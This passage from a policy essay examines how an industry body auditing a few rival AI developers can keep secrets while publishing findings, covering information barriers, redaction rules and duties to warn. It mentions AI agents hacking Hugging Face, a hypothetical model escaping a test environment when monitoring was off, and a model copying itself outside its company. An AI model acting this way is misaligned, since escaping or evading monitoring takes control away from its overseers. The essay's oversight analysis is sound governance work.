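A more technical remedy is to add a random number to the result before publishing it. Differential privacy is a formal version of this, with enough noise that the result would look much the same whatever any one contributor had reported. It can work well for a census of millions of people, because one person hardly affects the total. With three companies, the noise has to be large enough to hide an entire company. If each developer could report anything from 0 to 100 incidents, a standard method at a commonly used level of protection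 would make the published total wrong by 100 on average, which is useless when the true total is 90. With much weaker noise, of up to 10 incidents either way, A could still work out that B and C together had between 60 and 100. An auditor might also find it awkward to explain why it had published a number it knew was wrong.

It therefore seems wise for a body with three to six members to avoid averages of anything sensitive and to rely on written lessons, broad ranges and delayed publication. For some findings, the members could instead agree to publish their own figures by name, using a common definition. Past incident counts would suit this because they are useful to customers and researchers, not only to competitors. The main drawback is that a named company has a reason to count fewer incidents, so the auditor would have to check for any it left out.

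### Combined reports on AI developers

METR has probably gone furthest in combining confidential evidence from several frontier developers. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk of each company losing control of its AI systems, looking at the whole company rather than a single model. METR would then combine these assessments into regular public reports on whether the industry poses a significant near-term risk. The evidence would include tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects and information requested from the companies. In 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which drew on confidential information from four developers.

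An industry-wide conclusion can help a government decide whether to prepare for such a danger at all. But one developer that lost control of a powerful model could cause a catastrophe however careful the other three were, so the conclusion depends mostly on the riskiest one. If an evaluator reported a serious risk without naming the developer, all four would come under suspicion, and the government would still have to find out which one to inspect.

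Because the four companies are publicly named, each knows that an unattributed finding about another company must concern one of the other three. Four is also below the minimum number of contributors required by the former US antitrust safety zone for information exchanges. An evaluator can still describe weaknesses the companies share, but it can safely publish very few statistics about a group this small.

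An evaluator that also reports on companies by name has to be more careful still. METR, for example, had by November 2025 reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. If an evaluator cleared three of four developers in named reports and then described a serious problem in a combined report, readers would know that the problem was at the fourth. Before companies hand over any information, the evaluator should tell them which findings it will attribute to them by name. It should also check each new report against everything it has already published.

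## Which rules keep audit information away from rivals, and what do they cost?

Careful statistics protect developers' secrets only in what an industry body publishes. Its auditors could still give those secrets away in conversation, in a recommendation or at their next job, so the body also needs rules about who can see which information. Many of these rules have few drawbacks, but others make it harder for auditors to find problems or let a developer keep bad findings from the public.

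### Separate teams and locked files

The basic safeguard is an information barrier, a set of rules and technical limits that stops people on one engagement from seeing information from another or passing on their own. Law firms and banks have used them for decades. An auditor with three clients would give each one its own team, files and manager. The barrier also has to cover routine administration, because a shared staff timetable can reveal a client's release date.

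METR (2026) outlines its own barriers. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When it evaluates an unreleased model, only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

Most leaks are likely to be ordinary mistakes, like those METR lists as easy to make. Someone might put sensitive information in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside a meeting room, or bet in a public prediction market on something they know from work. Truthful denials can also leak information, because if evaluators deny having access to a model whenever they don't have it, people will notice when they stop denying it. METR therefore gives staff standard replies and rehearses awkward questions with new recruits.

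These measures work best against carelessness. An auditor who wants to tip off a friend at a rival can still do so from memory. Access logs, which record who opened which file, may deter some people and help to trace a leak. METR also feeds its logs into software that looks for unusual activity. Even so, attackers stole one of its access keys the month after it published the outline.

Information barriers matter even more when an evaluator has other business in the industry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists Accenture, a consultancy with many technology clients, among the company's evaluators. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open models from many of Anthropic's competitors.

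Auditors can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's office and take no copies. Anyone who broke into the auditor's systems would then find much less, and nobody could paste the documents into a rival's AI model by mistake. METR's evaluators already work on Anthropic's hardware, with internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

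Rules that protect audit information may also let a developer see what the auditors open and search for, and so work out which problem they suspect. Reuters reported that developers and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. That might prevent some theft of information, but staff would be less likely to admit a problem with a colleague listening. It would be better for an outsider to keep the access logs and show them to the developer only if there were reason to suspect a leak.

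Auditors should also wait before moving from one client to another, and wait longer if they saw training methods than if they saw only release dates. The body can enforce this by controlling assignments, but it has less power over auditors who resign. California, where most leading American developers are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so the body may have to rely on a former auditor's duty of confidentiality.

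### Clean teams

Companies that plan to merge have a similar problem. Each needs to know about the other's costs and customers to decide what the deal is worth, but they remain competitors until it closes, and it may fall through. They often appoint a "clean team" to review this information, made up of outside lawyers and consultants and sometimes a few employees who have no part in pricing or sales.

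The clean team studies both companies' raw data and gives the executives only a combined conclusion, for example that the merged company would save $200 million a year on transport. A lawyer usually checks the report before they see it. If the deal collapses, the team returns or destroys the data, and any employees who served on the team may have to stay out of certain jobs for a while.

Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets under controlled terms to outsiders such as potential acquirers, financial auditors and hired hackers. An AI industry body could copy the way acquirers separate the people who see the evidence from those who make commercial decisions. Directors and committee members from the developers would be treated like the acquirer's executives, and would see only conclusions that a lawyer had checked.

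Clean teams are only a partial comparison, because they usually do one job and disband within months. An industry body's auditors would return to the same three or six developers for years and learn more each time.

Destroying the material is also harder to justify after an audit, because auditors need to keep the papers that support their conclusions so that others can later check whether they did the work. American accountants generally have to keep theirs for seven years. An AI auditor could leave the most sensitive papers in a sealed archive at the developer and keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if the file were changed. It could then delete everything else.

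### Testing a model without taking it away

In a secure computing environment, an auditor sends tests to a model and gets back only approved kinds of results, while the weights stay under the developer's control. Some hardware can also encrypt data while processing it, which could keep the auditor's test questions secret from the developer.

Simple versions of this already exist. METR, for example, allows access only from approved devices and lets researchers see results only from models they have permission to study. Stronger versions for frontier models need more research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure among its priorities, and Brundage and colleagues call for pilot tests of the methods that their two highest assurance levels would require.

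Using AI to summarize secret material is also mainly a proposal. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether managers ignored warnings about a dangerous model, but the warnings are in 5,000 messages full of training secrets. An AI system could read the messages and report how many people raised concerns and what happened next, so no outsider would carry the training secrets to another client.

The auditor would have to trust the system that wrote the summary. If the developer supplied that system, the auditor would be relying on the company's own product to describe the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. That review is useful as a second opinion, but it isn't independent. An auditor could instead choose an open-weight model, run it on the developer's computers, and have one person read a random sample of the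 original messages.

Restricted access also limits which checks are possible. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an assessor may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules to repeat a developer's tests, and this may be infeasible if the tests depend on company secrets. The assessor can review the design of the tests instead, but the Forum accepts that this cannot catch mistakes made while running them. An audit report should therefore specify which tests the auditor repeated and which it only read about.

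### Meetings between competitors

Members of an industry body also need rules for their own meetings. A competition lawyer should approve the agenda, attend, and stop any discussion of prices, customers, release dates or plans for computing power. Someone should keep minutes. If a director asks whether the others expect to release anything before summer, the lawyer can end the discussion before anyone answers. This also protects directors who would have stayed silent, because EU courts can treat silence as taking part.

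Hanley and Rao want AI safety talks to have a proper structure until the federal government provides real leadership. They see this as the alternative to an antitrust exemption. Putting structure first seems right, because developers can adopt good meeting rules immediately, while an exemption might also protect badly run meetings.

The precautions Mondaq recommends would suit such talks. It advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, keep making their own commercial decisions, and consider whether the arrangement could shut anyone out.

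Existing audits raise fewer of these problems because developers mostly negotiate with evaluators without rivals present. But the signatories of the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly about standards. Those meetings would benefit from an independent chair and published minutes as well as a lawyer, because outsiders have good reason to worry about what six competitors might agree in private.

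### Four versions of a report

An auditor can protect secrets and still inform others by writing different versions of its report. Suppose the auditor finds that a developer's unreleased model escaped from a test environment twice because the monitoring software was switched off at weekends.

The developer's board should get the full report, including the logs, the names of the managers responsible, and any training method that made the model more likely to escape. A regulator needs a fuller version than anyone else outside the company, covering the model's dangerous abilities, both escapes, and the evidence. That version can leave out the training method unless the regulator needs it to understand the danger.

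The industry body's staff need to know that the developer failed the requirement on continuous monitoring and has 30 days to fix it. They can tell other members to check that their monitoring works at weekends, without explaining why. The public version should disclose the serious monitoring failure, the deadline for fixing it, and the kinds of detail left out.

Developers have some legitimate reasons to remove material. Anthropic mentions commercial secrets about computing power and training, and information that could help malicious people. But a developer that decides for itself what is sensitive can also hide material that is only embarrassing.

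Anthropic currently sorts evaluators into three tiers with different rules, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, those in the middle see more and can publish without approval, and only METR is in the highest. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while the evaluators learn how its models work. New evaluators may well make more mistakes, but they are also the least able to resist pressure from a company whose access they need.

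OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes, let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

No interested party should have sole control over redactions. The developer might hide bad findings, and the auditor might publish a trade secret without recognising it. An industry body's board would be worse than either, because the developer's rivals may sit on it. The developer should mark the passages it wants removed and give a reason for each from a list agreed before the audit. If the auditor disagrees, a referee who works for neither side should decide within a few days. Instructions for making a weapon should stay out of the public version until any dispute about them is settled.

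The process also needs a deadline, because a long enough delay works like a veto. If an auditor finishes its report two weeks before a model's release and the developer can take a month to review it, customers will start using the model before they can read about its problems.

Finally, readers should know when something important is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* begins with a statement that, except where noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Any auditor could include a similar one-sentence statement.

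### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much withheld material can matter. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's argument that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. They read the internal version of the report, with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The withheld examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

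Someone who had read only the public report, which has a detailed appendix on monitoring, could reasonably have had a higher opinion of Anthropic's safeguards than someone who had also read the review. After reading the review, they could still believe that the models of July 2026 were fairly safe, but they would have much less reason to expect the same of more capable models. This change rests partly on examples that the reader still cannot see.

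Anthropic did not use its veto. After hearing the company's comments, METR made only small changes, none to its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but the case does not show that vetoes are harmless, because the public might never learn of a review that a developer blocked completely.

Earlier reviews suggest ways to show readers what a company's involvement has changed. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disclosed that it had seen five passages that were not in the public version. In May, METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews of another Anthropic report, with an appendix on the differences.

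METR's next review of the August report covered the automation of AI research and showed that small differences in wording can matter. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

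METR's longer assessment, published alongside this review, took more than two months, and Anthropic redacted much of its key evidence. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers could not check one of the most worrying findings.

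METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same material, so a second evaluator or a government institute should read the full version and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

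Auditors would still face some pressure even with better redaction rules. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in 2026. According to Reuters, the two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed some of its emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and editing. An industry body could reduce some of this pressure by making access after an incident a condition of membership, so that auditors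 would not need an invitation.

### What barriers stop an auditor from learning

Strict barriers between clients waste some of the knowledge that makes a shared auditor useful. For example, the teams at developers B and C may never hear that developer A's filter fails on very long documents.

Developers may also show less to an auditor they share with rivals. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR's team at Anthropic is separated from the rest of METR. Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may work for its rivals. Both precautions are understandable, but separating the team also makes it harder for colleagues to notice if it has become too sympathetic to the company. Each team should have at least one senior reviewer from outside who can see all its evidence and works on no other developer's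 audit.

Separate teams are also expensive. An industry body with three teams as large as METR's at Anthropic would need 18 auditors, plus any reviewers, and it might not find three good specialists in every subject.

The body could recover much of the lost knowledge by sharing methods but not results. METR already does something like this. Its staff can generally see its own tasks, tools and methods, but each evaluation of an unreleased model uses a private copy of the code. After finding the fault at A, an industry body's auditors could write a general test for long documents, and a reviewer could remove anything that pointed to A. The body could update its standard set of tests every three months, adding this test along with others taken from published research, and use the set on all its members.

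B might still guess that somebody had failed a test like this, though it would not know who or when. A warning about a dangerous fault would still have to go out immediately and anonymously, without waiting for the next batch of tests.

Confidentiality can also keep well-informed people out of public debate. METR tells its staff to avoid sweeping comments, such as saying that no developer is close to a certain ability, except in official communications. This rule is sensible because people might treat a casual remark as a leak, but it may stop an evaluator from speaking up when they know a politician is badly wrong about the latest models.

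### When an auditor should break confidence

Some dangers are too serious to keep confidential. Suppose an auditor discovers that an unreleased model has copied itself to a computer outside the company, and the managers want a month to investigate quietly. If the contract has no exception for emergencies, the auditor must either break it or say nothing.

American accountants have had a procedure for a similar problem since 1995. An auditor who finds that a listed company has probably broken the law must normally tell its managers and make sure the audit committee knows. If the violation is serious and the managers do not deal with it, the auditor may have to report to the full board, which then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board does not, the auditor must send its own report to the Commission by the end of the next business day.

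This procedure lets the company act first but gives it little time to stall. An AI version would need to cover dangers as well as crimes, since keeping a dangerous model might not break any law. Federal law protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to officials to report a suspected violation of the law, but that might not help an auditor who reported something dangerous but legal. The audit contract should therefore explicitly permit such warnings.

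The contract should also define which emergencies count, such as stolen weights, a model outside the company's control, or a model without working safeguards that could help someone kill many people. It should name an official who can be reached at any hour, to help avoid a repeat of OpenAI's late message to a general inbox in Australia. Rivals need a warning only if the danger could affect their own systems, and the warning should include only enough detail for them to protect themselves.

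A duty to warn could make developers' staff less frank with auditors, just as the nuclear industry feared that publishing its evaluations would make plant staff less frank. Auditors might also report too much if they could be punished for silence but not for a false alarm. Limiting the duty to a short list of emergencies would help with both problems, as would requiring two senior auditors to agree to a warning, unless waiting for the second would put lives at risk.

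### A protocol for three rivals

An industry body that audited developers A, B and C could start with these rules:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| Each developer has its own audit team and files. A neutral scheduler offers each team free dates without explaining who has the others. | Auditors have fewer secrets to pass on, and timetables reveal less about releases. |
| Auditors wait at least six months before working on another member, and longer if they saw its training methods. | Release plans soon become useless to a rival, but methods may not. |
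| The most sensitive files stay on the developer's computers, and an outsider keeps the access logs. | A thief finds less at the auditor, and the developer cannot watch the investigation. |
| Directors and committee members from A, B and C never see drafts or raw findings. | They work for the auditee or its competitors. |
| A competition lawyer attends every meeting of the members and stops any discussion of future plans. | The meetings could otherwise help the members to coordinate. |
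| The body turns lessons from each audit into general tests and adds them in batches every three months. | All the members benefit, and it is harder to tell whose fault inspired a test. |
| The developer's board gets the full report, the regulator gets the evidence it needs to act, the body's staff get a summary, and the public gets a redacted version. | Each reader can act without learning unnecessary secrets. |
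| The developer has ten working days to request redactions from an agreed list of categories. A referee then has five to settle disputes, and nobody can veto the report. | The developer can protect real secrets but cannot bury or endlessly delay a bad finding. |
| A second evaluator reads the full report and publishes an opinion on whether the evidence supports it. | The public cannot check evidence that it cannot see. |
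| Auditors warn a named official within 24 hours if they find one of the listed emergencies. | Confidentiality should not delay help when lives are at risk. |
| The body seals the working papers for seven years and deletes its other copies. | Investigators can check the audit later, and there is less to steal in the meantime. |
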